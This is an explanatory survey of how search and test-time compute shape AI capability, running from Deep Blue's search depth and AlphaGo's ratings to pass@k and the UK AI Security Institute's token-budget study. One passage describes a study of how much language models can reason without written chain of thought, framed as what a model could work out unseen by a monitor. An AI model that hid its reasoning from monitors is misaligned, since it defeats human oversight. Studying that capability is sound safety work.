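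Technical detail was still hard to find two years after the match. In a September 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, Finney (1999) reported finding nothing detailed on IBM's website, though Hsu's article on the chip had appeared that spring. The article explained how the machine divided a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies in software, 30 processors searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but about two-thirds of the depth, and it contained most of the complicated extensions. According to Hsu, these extensions took forcing lines to about 40 plies in the match.

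The full account of Deep Blue circulated as a preprint in August 2001 and appeared in a journal in 2002. It gives pseudo-code for the credit scheme, but the function that decides how much credit a move earns appears only as a name. Campbell and colleagues describe what earns credit but do not list the amounts or the margin by which a move must beat its alternatives to count as singular. Another programmer could build a similar search from the paper but could not reproduce Deep Blue's exactly.

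| Property of the search | Figure from Campbell and colleagues | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 126 million positions per second on average | Searches of over a minute in the 1997 match |
| Full-width depth | 12.2 plies in three minutes | A line fitted to depths and times from the match |
| Cost of selective search | About two plies of full-width depth | The team's experiments, without details |
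| Deepest lines in a 12-ply search | 29 to 40 plies | Two positions on a 24-chip version, partly estimated |
| Parallel efficiency | About 8% in tactical positions, 12% in quiet ones | Indirect evidence |
| Playing strength gained from extensions | None given | |

Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for the deepest lines are estimates. They could not measure these lines directly because part of each was searched inside the chips, so they simulated the chips' search and added the result to the depth the software had reached. The extensions went about equally deep in both positions, although one was full of tactics and players would not normally call the other tactical.

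The published accounts are also hard to reconcile on pruning (skipping moves that look irrelevant). Hsu wrote in 1999 that the chip supported pruning in the last few plies before quiescence search. Campbell and colleagues say that early research on pruning gave too little evidence to justify building it into the hardware search, and they describe one minor pruning rule. If the chips did prune moves in those last plies, the 12.2 plies were not strictly full-width.

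### Estimating depth from speed

Someone with only IBM's speed figure in 1997 could have estimated the depth of the search. Tournament play allowed about three minutes a move, so the machine could examine N = 200 million × 180 = 3.6 × 10^10 positions. Setting N = b^(d/2) and solving for d gives

d = 2 × ln N / ln b = 2 × ln(3.6 × 10^10) / ln 35 ≈ 13.7 plies.

The result depends little on the inputs. It is 14.3 plies with 30 legal moves and 13.2 with 40. It is 13.4 with the 126 million positions per second that the team later reported, and only 14.6 even with the billion per second planned in 1995. Searching one more ply takes about √35, or 5.9, times as many positions, close to the factor of six that Hsu and colleagues had found in practice.

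The reported depth was 12.2 plies, so the estimate was 1.5 plies too high. The error is only 12% in depth but much larger in positions. A perfectly ordered tree of 12.2 plies has about 2.6 billion leaves, and at IBM's speed Deep Blue would have examined 14 times as many.

Several things used up the extra positions. The machine did not always try the best move first, quiescence search added captures and checks, and processors working in parallel sometimes searched positions that turned out not to matter. The search extensions also used up positions, which reduced the full-width depth by about two plies. The 480 chips together could in theory search about a billion positions per second, but some were idle at times, and the average of 126 million already allows for this.

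This extra work exceeds the gap. Two plies alone amount to a factor of 35, and quiescence search adds another factor of two to four. Without its selective search, Deep Blue would have reached about 14.2 plies, which is more than the formula allows even with perfect ordering, so something must also have saved work. The software kept a table of positions it had already searched and could reuse the results when different move orders led to the same position. Many positions also have fewer than 35 legal moves, and the chips may have pruned some. The formula ignores both the extra work and these savings, and its estimate was close partly because the resulting errors cancelled.

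An outsider could therefore have guessed the nominal depth to within two plies but learned almost nothing about the extensions. A machine that searched every line to 14 plies could have had the same speed as one that searched every line to 12 plies and forcing lines to 40. Campbell and colleagues chose the second design after Deep Thought lost a correspondence game to the American player Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than it had.

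### The dispute over "12(6)"

Deep Blue's logs recorded search depth in a form such as "12(6)", and chess programmers argued for years about what it meant. If the 6 counted plies searched in hardware after 12 in software, the machine had searched every line to 18 plies. If the 6 was part of the 12, or described something else, the machine had searched every line to only 12.

In December 1999 Vincent Diepeveen, who wrote the chess program Diep, assumed that Deep Blue had examined 800 million positions per second and concluded that its search was inefficient. Penery (1999), in *Re: Diep fullwidth vs Deep Blue fullwidth*, replied that the real speed was at most 250 million. Diepeveen had also calculated a maximum depth of 17 plies, but Penery put the depth at 11 or 12 plies full-width, with extensions to well over 40.

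*Re: DEEP BLUES AVERAGE PLY?* (Diepeveen, August 2002) used the arithmetic of alpha-beta search to argue that Deep Blue did not search 18 plies. With 40 legal moves per position, even a perfectly ordered 18-ply search has about 2 × 40^9 leaves, or 5.2 × 10^14. At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue could search only 2.3 × 10^10 positions in three minutes. The shortfall is a factor of about 23,000, far more than uncertainty about the branching factor or the speed could explain. Diepeveen was less successful in arguing that the 6 in brackets could not be a hardware depth because the published paper gave the chips only four or five plies.

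Hsu answered the question in an online session that October. The thread containing Diepeveen's (2002) own interpretation, *Re: Q&A with Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, quotes Hsu as saying that 12 was the brute-force depth, without extensions or quiescence search, and that 6 was the maximum depth allowed in hardware. This fits the chip article's division of a 12-ply search and the full paper's average of 12.2 plies, so it settles the main question in favour of 12.

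Hsu added that the principal variation, the line the machine expected both sides to play, could go up to six plies deeper before quiescence search. It is not obvious how this follows from a hardware limit, and nobody could ask him to explain because a third party was passing on the questions. Diepeveen took Hsu to mean that the chips searched a varying number of the 12 plies, up to six.

### From plies to playing strength

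Depth matters to an outside estimate only if it can be converted into playing strength. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%.

Researchers have tried to find the value of a ply by making a program play a copy of itself that searches one ply less. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories did this first, with his machine Belle. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected the earlier results and added a much larger experiment with the commercial program Fritz 6.

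| Program and year | Depths in plies | Games per match | Elo points per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| Belle, 1983 | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
| Hitech, 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| Lotech, 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
| Phoenix, 1996 | 4–9 | 20 | 228 |
| The Turk, 1997 | 3–9 | 80 | 200 |
| Fritz 6, 2000 | 5–12 | 1,050–3,000 | 159 for the sixth ply, 84 for the twelfth |

The older results agree more closely than we would expect from so few games. Heinz estimates the standard error of a score w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n). For a 76% score over 20 games, this is nearly 10 percentage points, and the 95% range is about 50 to 500 Elo points. Averaging over several matches reduces the error but hides any change in the value of a ply with depth. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments measured the value of a ply reliably.

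Heinz's own matches had enough games to show that an extra ply adds less as the search gets deeper. The deeper version of Fritz scored 71% at six plies against five, and 62% at twelve against eleven. At twelve plies it lost about as often as at six, but won less and drew more. The gains were smaller at the greater depths at 95% confidence, and Haworth recalculated the confidence levels and found they appeared to be better than Heinz had first stated. Both copies of Fritz used their normal extensions, so these figures are for an extra ply added to a selective search. Guid and Bratko (2007) found that the returns from deeper search also depend on the position and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, so one program's figure may not apply to another.

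An error of 1.5 plies in Deep Blue's search depth would change its estimated rating by about 125 Elo points at the lowest rate in the table and 370 at the highest. The smaller figure is the gap between two strong grandmasters, and the larger is close to the gap between Kasparov and Deep Thought when they met in 1989.

The Deep Blue team used a similar conversion to set its target speed. Kasparov was rated about 350 points above Deep Thought in 1989, and Hsu and colleagues added another 200 to the gap because he had studied the machine's games. At 200 points per ply, closing a 550-point gap takes about three more plies. Each ply requires six times the speed, and Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions per second, so the target was about 150 million. If each ply added only 84 points, as Fritz's twelfth did, closing the gap would take six or seven plies and at least 30 billion positions per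 second.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at close to the speed the team had forecast, but this does not confirm the forecast's figure of 200 points per ply. The forecast assumed that all the improvement would come from speed, and the team had also greatly expanded the machine's chess knowledge in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues had also noticed that Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree the rival machine Hitech, played well above the strength that Belle's results implied for their speed. They did not know why, but one of their conjectures was that selective search did not work well in Belle's time, whereas all the top programs used it by the late 1980s. If so, an estimate based on speed and Belle's curve would have underrated Deep Thought by leaving out its search extensions.

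### What singular extensions were worth

The designers at first thought the extensions mattered a great deal. Their program ChipTest won the North American computer chess championship in 1987. Many people credited its speed, but Anantharaman and colleagues wrote in 1988 that there was evidence that singular extensions were the major factor.

Later measurements were less favourable. In the newsgroup discussion *Singular extensions*, Komputer Korner (1998) cited a recent journal report of Thomas Anantharaman's 1990 finding that the extensions roughly broke even, because the extra search needed to detect singular moves cancelled the gain. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the rival program Cray Blitz, replied that the finding came from collections of tactical test positions. In real games, he had seen Deep Thought find winning combinations about ten moves before its opponents did. His examples show that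 the extensions could find combinations other programs missed, but not how many points they earned over a season of games.

Measuring those points takes a lot of computation. Anantharaman (1991) suggested that a reasonable standard was an estimate within 20 rating points at 95% confidence. By Heinz's formula, two nearly equal versions of a program would need to play more than 1,100 games to meet that standard. At the tournament pace of three minutes a move, testing one rule would have taken a machine many months.

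Testing on a fixed set of positions takes less computation. Beal and Smith (1995) compared several extension rules by how many positions a program had to examine. Singular extensions helped greatly when added to a plain fixed-depth search. They made things worse when the program already extended checks and recaptures and used null moves, which let one side pass. The other rules had probably already found much of what singular extensions find, with less searching. The value of an undisclosed extension therefore depends on the rest of the search, and an outsider cannot simply add a standard number of points for it.

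The best evidence of what the extensions were worth to Deep Blue itself is the two plies of full-width depth that the team gave up for them. At the rates in the table, two plies are worth between about 170 and 490 Elo points. If the trade did not weaken the machine, the extensions added at least that much to a 12-ply search. The net gain over a plain 14-ply search could have been zero or more, and Campbell and colleagues do not estimate it. Hsu wrote that some experiments suggested the machine would play significantly better if the full set of extensions continued down to quiescence search, but building them into the chip was too risky in the time available.

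Speed alone clearly does not explain Deep Blue's strength. In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single Deep Blue chip to about the same search speed as the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games it played against two leading PC programs. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. With speed nearly equal, the advantage must have come mostly from the evaluation function and the way the machine searched, though the games do not show how much each contributed. Hsu warned that the result had no bearing on the chip's real playing strength, because it had won by repeatedly exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the PC programs.

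### Six games against Kasparov

Matches against other programs could not show whether a strong human would find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. In 1984 the International Master David Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although they were of comparable strength, because he knew where computers went wrong. The first Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games in February 1996, then lost the last two. According to Hsu, Kasparov had found its weak points. No calculation from search speed or depth would have accounted for that kind of loss.

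For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and rebuilt the evaluation function. Campbell and colleagues judged the search acceptable and spent most of their time on evaluation. Deep Blue went from losing 4–2 to winning 3.5–2.5, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from chess knowledge. Each match had only six games, so the improvement itself could have been luck.

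Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three against Kasparov, who was rated about 2815. Hsu put Deep Blue's performance at about 2875 but added that the sample was too small to take the figure very seriously. The standard error on its 58% score is about 15 percentage points, so the 95% range for its true expected score is roughly 28% to 88%. This corresponds to an Elo rating between 160 points below Kasparov's and 350 above, or about 2650 to 3170. Even this range is approximate, because the calculation assumes six independent games by an unchanged machine, and the team adjusted the evaluation function's weights between games.

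Deep Blue Jr., the 24-chip version, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project. Hsu took this to mean a rating above 2700, but those grandmasters were not preparing for a title match against it. The full 1997 machine played only its six games against Kasparov. With a similar share of draws, it would have needed about 100 games to estimate its rating relative to his to within 50 points.

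## Go programs: playing strength with and without search

Deep Blue always used its evaluation function and search together, so nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. The contribution of search is easier to measure in Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The neural networks in Google DeepMind's Go programs can pick a move without looking ahead, so the company could run the same network with and without search.

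### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a game tree one position at a time and concentrates on the moves that look best so far. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the form that DeepMind used in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability for every move, along with a value that estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search consists of many simulations, each with four steps:

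1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches one that it has not yet examined. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected.
2. Expand. It adds the new position and its legal moves to the tree.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position to get the move probabilities and the value.
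4. Update. It goes back along the path, adding one visit to each move and including the new value in each average.

When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move with the most visits. The bonus is

U = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to that move, and c sets how widely the search explores.

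Suppose that c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Move B has P = 0.1, only four visits and an average value of 0.05, so its total is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The search tries B next, although A looks better. If B's average stays at 0.05, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after five more visits the search returns to A. If B proves strong, its average rises and the search keeps visiting it, so the search can end up favoring B even though the network gave A a higher probability.

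### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero in a tournament against older programs, with five seconds per move. They also entered its network without search, playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability.

| Program | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | One machine with 4 TPUs |
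| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | One machine with 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Many machines, 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Many machines, 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | Not stated |

TPUs are chips Google designed to run neural networks. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the versions that beat the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against top players without a loss.

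Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same parameters. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. No one could check that figure by playing, and the rating gap depends on results against opponents of intermediate strength, so its rough size matters more than its exact value. The network alone was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion, but with search it was far stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol.

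Someone who knew only the architecture would therefore be unable to say whether the system was stronger or weaker than the best human players. Even with a copy of the parameters, they couldn't tell until they chose a search method and how much computation to give it. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by training four networks on the same games and combining each with the same search. Replacing the older type of layer with a newer one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600. Together, the two changes still added much less than the search did.

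The 2,130-point difference also understates what search contributed, because it measures only the gain from searching during play. During training, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations to choose each move, and DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices, so the network playing alone had already learned from search.

### AlphaGo changed after its description

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind described that version in *Nature* on 27 January 2016. It used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and its search played quick games to the end from the positions it reached. The version that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 was similar but had larger networks and longer training. Its position-judging network learned from fast games between copies of the full program, while the earlier one learned from games played by the move-proposing network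 alone. DeepMind published these differences in the AlphaGo Zero paper, 19 months after the match.

Most forecasters expected Lee to win. *Nature* collected predictions when the paper came out, and Scientific American reprinted them in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed a program that solved draughts, said he would bet on Lee. He thought that AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two, given more work and computing power, and noted that Deep Blue had taken eight years to go from beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, who had heard more about AlphaGo, gave each side a 50% chance.

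Other professionals judged AlphaGo mainly by its games against Fan. According to *Part 4* (2016), from a blog series on the match, almost none of the strongest players thought AlphaGo would win. They pointed to AlphaGo's apparent mistakes and to errors by Fan that Lee was unlikely to make. The University of Toronto reported that professionals gave AlphaGo a 5% to 10% chance in each game.

AlphaGo won 4–1 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). If the games were independent, a program with a 5% chance of winning each game would win at least four out of five about once in 33,000 matches, and one with a 10% chance would do so about once in 2,200. A program with a 50% chance would do so almost one time in five, so Hajin Lee's estimate fits this result best. Schaeffer was right that more work and computing power could close the gap, but DeepMind closed it within weeks of his prediction.

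The professionals' forecast may have failed even though they judged the published October version well. A 5% to 10% chance of winning each game puts that version about 380 to 510 Elo points below Lee Sedol. DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Lee, the March version, 595 points above AlphaGo Fan, the October version. Adding that difference puts the March version 80 to 210 points above Lee Sedol, with a 62% to 77% chance of winning each game. This calculation is rough, because the ratings come from fast games between programs and may not carry over to long games against a person.

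Even AlphaGo's developers were not sure how strong the new version was. A team member quoted by the University of Toronto said that Fan's games gave them a reference point for the program's strength in October, but that they did not know its current ability against someone as strong as Lee. According to the University of Alberta, Lee had only ten early AlphaGo games to study, all played by the older version.

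### AlphaZero, Stockfish and the match conditions

The dispute over AlphaZero was about the test. DeepMind adapted AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., December 2017) announced a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

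The preprint gave the main conditions. Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish 8 ran 64 search threads with one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already searched, and AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Neither program could search during its opponent's turn.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, thought these conditions made the result "not particularly meaningful". He told Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that a fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from spending extra time at critical points. The version was a year old, its memory was far too small for 64 threads, and no one had tested it much with that many. He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions.

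The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing AlphaZero's to a Google supercomputer and Stockfish's to his laptop. The comparison was inaccurate for the match itself, because DeepMind used thousands of TPUs only in training. But there was no obvious way to equalise the hardware, since Stockfish could not use TPUs and DeepMind had designed AlphaZero for them.

A year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match that answered most of the complaints.

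| Condition | Preprint, 2017 | Full paper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the computer championship |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

The memory figure for 2018 comes from *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, which also reports that Stockfish had tables of perfect endgame play. In further matches, AlphaZero beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The paper's supplement included pseudocode, so other programmers had more to work from.

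The critics were wrong about the winner but right that the conditions affected the margin. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.5%, reducing its lead from about 100 Elo points to 52. The 95% ranges for the lead are roughly 68 to 134 and 44 to 60, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Draws rose from 72% to 84% of games, as Romstad had expected. ChessBase called the two results roughly the same and gave AlphaZero's 2018 lead as 104 points, but that figure does not match the published wins, draws and losses. Several conditions changed together, so the two matches cannot show how much each one mattered.

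Search speed would have been a poor guide to the result of the 2018 match, in which AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the network focuses the search on the most promising lines, and that averaging many values lets the network's errors cancel. Alpha-beta search can instead carry the largest error back to the choice of move.

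The ranking also seems to depend on the time allowed per move. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *AlphaZero* read the preprint's graph as showing Stockfish clearly ahead at a tenth of a second per move and AlphaZero slightly ahead at one second. If that reading is right, someone who tested only very fast games would have picked the wrong program for tournament play.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

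AlphaGo Zero's two ratings show how much one amount of search added to one network. Jones (2021) measured how much search could replace a given amount of training, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. Hex on small boards is simple enough that he could train many programs and compare them with perfect play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models, saved about 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and varied how much they searched.

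Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. If T is training compute and S is search compute per move, two programs have about the same strength when

S₂ / S₁ = (T₁ / T₂)^1.18,

where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. Strength also rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, at the same rate on every board size, until play was nearly perfect.

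Suppose a program uses one of Jones's networks and examines 64 positions, or nodes, per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses Jones's data, gives about 4.1 million FLOP per node for that network, so each move takes about 2.6 × 10^8 FLOP. A network of the same size with a tenth of the training would need 15 times as much search to play equally well, or 960 nodes and about 4 × 10^9 FLOP per move. With ten times the training, it would need only about four nodes. With a hundred times, the formula gives 0.3 of a node, but the program must run the network at least once, so at that point extra training can no longer reduce the search.

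The rate is not the same at every level of play. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiment and fitted

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M),

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes, E is a constant, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves. Among weak programs, a tenfold difference in training was worth a factor of about 40 in search. Among strong ones, a factor of 40 in training was worth only about 13 in search, or roughly five for each factor of ten. The program with a tenth of the training would therefore need anywhere from about 310 to 2,560 nodes to match the original, depending on how strong the original was. Near perfect play, the exchange disappeared altogether, because a larger network could not replace search.

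Jones could measure the rate because he could vary training length and search independently. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* isolates the effect of search by using networks trained with 64-node searches and changing only the number of nodes during play. Jones also published his code and data, so others could check the result.

A description of a finished system usually covers one network, one amount of training and one search budget. Estimating the rate at which search can replace training requires at least two such data points, and the missing ones can't be inferred from the architecture. Villalobos and Atkinson found that their curves also depended on how the developer increased model size and training together, so they fitted the formula only to models trained under one such plan. The figures from Hex are therefore weak evidence about a different game or a language model, although Forethought's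 *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites both Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson to support a rate for language models. If a closed system has an adjustable search budget, customers can measure how much its performance improves with search, but only the developer can retrain it to measure how much it improves with training.

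## How scores rise with test-time compute in language models

A Go program uses extra computation to add positions to its search tree, while a language model can use it in several ways. Published scores often lack the details needed to tell how much computation the model used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reviewed 61 sources of benchmark scores, including system cards, preprints and leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token budget and 46% did not report how many answers the model could submit in one run. Anyone reading such a score has to estimate how much it would change with a different budget.

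### Ways to spend computation on an answer

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is longer reasoning, which researchers call serial scaling. The model writes more tokens before it answers, and each new token can build on the ones before it. For an agent, this means taking more steps.

Parallel scaling means giving the model the same question several times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and some may succeed where others fail. To choose which answer to submit, a program can take a majority vote among the final answers, or a checker can examine each one. The checker may be a set of software tests, a proof verifier or a language model.

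A program can also search explicitly through partial solutions by scoring unfinished lines of reasoning and continuing the most promising ones, much as AlphaGo Zero does with moves. A closed product may combine all of these methods but show the customer only one answer.

### Answers without written reasoning

A model that has to answer at once is in the same position as AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models in this condition, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), for *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT), before the answer. The 43 benchmarks included mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and tool use.

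The researchers report the results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. To find it, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time and found where it crosses 50%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. They also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to answer it in eight tries. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

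The horizon without reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study by METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents do long tasks, found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with reasoning allowed. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say has produced most gains since GPT-4. If both trends held for the same tasks, the ratio of the horizon with reasoning to the horizon without it would double about once a year, and a description of the model alone would account for less and less of what the system can do.

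The three-minute figure is approximate because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. The figure is also a lower bound, because a model trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately. The researchers wanted to know how much a model could work out without a monitor seeing it, and they do not claim that current models hide their reasoning.

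### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its tasks, so it depends on how p varies between tasks. A single-attempt score is not enough to determine that variation. All three models in the table score 2% with one attempt.

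| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.04 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 on 2% of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With a hundred attempts, the first model scores 38 points more than the second. With ten, the gap is less than two points, which an ordinary benchmark could easily miss. The third model's score doesn't rise with more attempts because it always solves the same few tasks.

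In practice, evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

The estimate works only up to k = n, since nobody can draw a group of 100 from 16 attempts.

### Recognising the correct attempt

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. If the system has to hand in a single answer,

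P(correct submission) = P(at least one attempt is correct) × P(the system chooses a correct one, given that there is one).

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the two factors separately in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They had each of five low-cost reasoning models write three programs for each of 100 competitive programming problems. They then compared ways of choosing among the same programs.

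| Way of choosing | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with nothing to choose | 419 |
| The same model judges the three programs | 376 |
| The same judge, keeping the first program if it returns no choice | 437 |
| The program that passes most of the problem's public examples | 453 |
| At least one of the three is correct | 457 |

The public examples are sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem, while hidden tests decide the grade. Running the public examples recovered nearly every correct program at a lower cost than the model judge. The judge did worse than a single attempt, mostly because it often returned no usable choice. Someone who saw only the 376 would conclude that extra computation hurts these models at programming, but the same attempts could support a gain of nearly seven points.

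The mathematics problems had no examples to run. Majority voting over three answers gave 182 correct submissions out of 292, and a judge with the same fallback gave 186, a difference that chance could explain. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted one for only 30. Voting can fail when one mistake is common. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win, while pass@k rises towards 100%.

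*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy, gives a similar result for a task without a simple check. Combining three runs used three times the tokens and changed the average score by −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote. Picking the best run using the reference answer, which a user doesn't have, added 4.5 points.

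A model can also check and revise its own work. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd,

where p is now the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if p is below r/(r + d). Suppose a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. The break-even accuracy is 67%, so a model that starts at 80% loses two points by revising. Better models have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

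Yang and colleagues also compared costs. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 46 correct answers out of 60 with one attempt to 52 with three attempts and a judge, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and normally more expensive model, got 57 with one attempt at $0.103 per problem. On tasks in simulated phone and web applications, the best low-cost result was 82 out of 160, compared with 148 for Opus. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with one attempt at about half the cost of Opus. Each configuration was run only once per task, so differences of a few answers mean little.

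### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The most thorough comparison across benchmarks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems (McFadyen et al., June 2026). AISI ran six models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also included its earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, all older than GPT-6 Astra.

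Every model in the main experiment used the same simple harness. The model had tools for the four tests of software, mathematics and cybersecurity skills and for the simulated network attack, but not for the medical and academic questions. When the working history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using a summary the model wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each one the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try something quite different. The run ended early if a separate language model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

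The researchers ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In the other, called oracle feedback, the model was told whether its answer was correct or, on the medical questions, how many points it had earned. A fully correct answer ended these runs. All the cybersecurity runs used feedback on success.

For each run i, let s_i be the best score among its submissions and κ_i the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's inference curve is

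S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark's curve is the average over runs. If three of a task's five runs succeed, after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the other two fail, the curve reaches 20% by one million tokens, 40% by five million and 60% by ten million. One experiment with a high token limit therefore gives the score at every lower limit, if the model would have worked the same way under that limit.

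The table shows the average gain from the budget typical of published evaluations to the budget in the study. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain and spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
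| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench, difficult medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Cyber CTFs, finding a hidden text by breaking security | 71 | 2.5–50 million | 50 million | Not given |
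| The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network | 1 | 10–100 million | 100 million | Not given |

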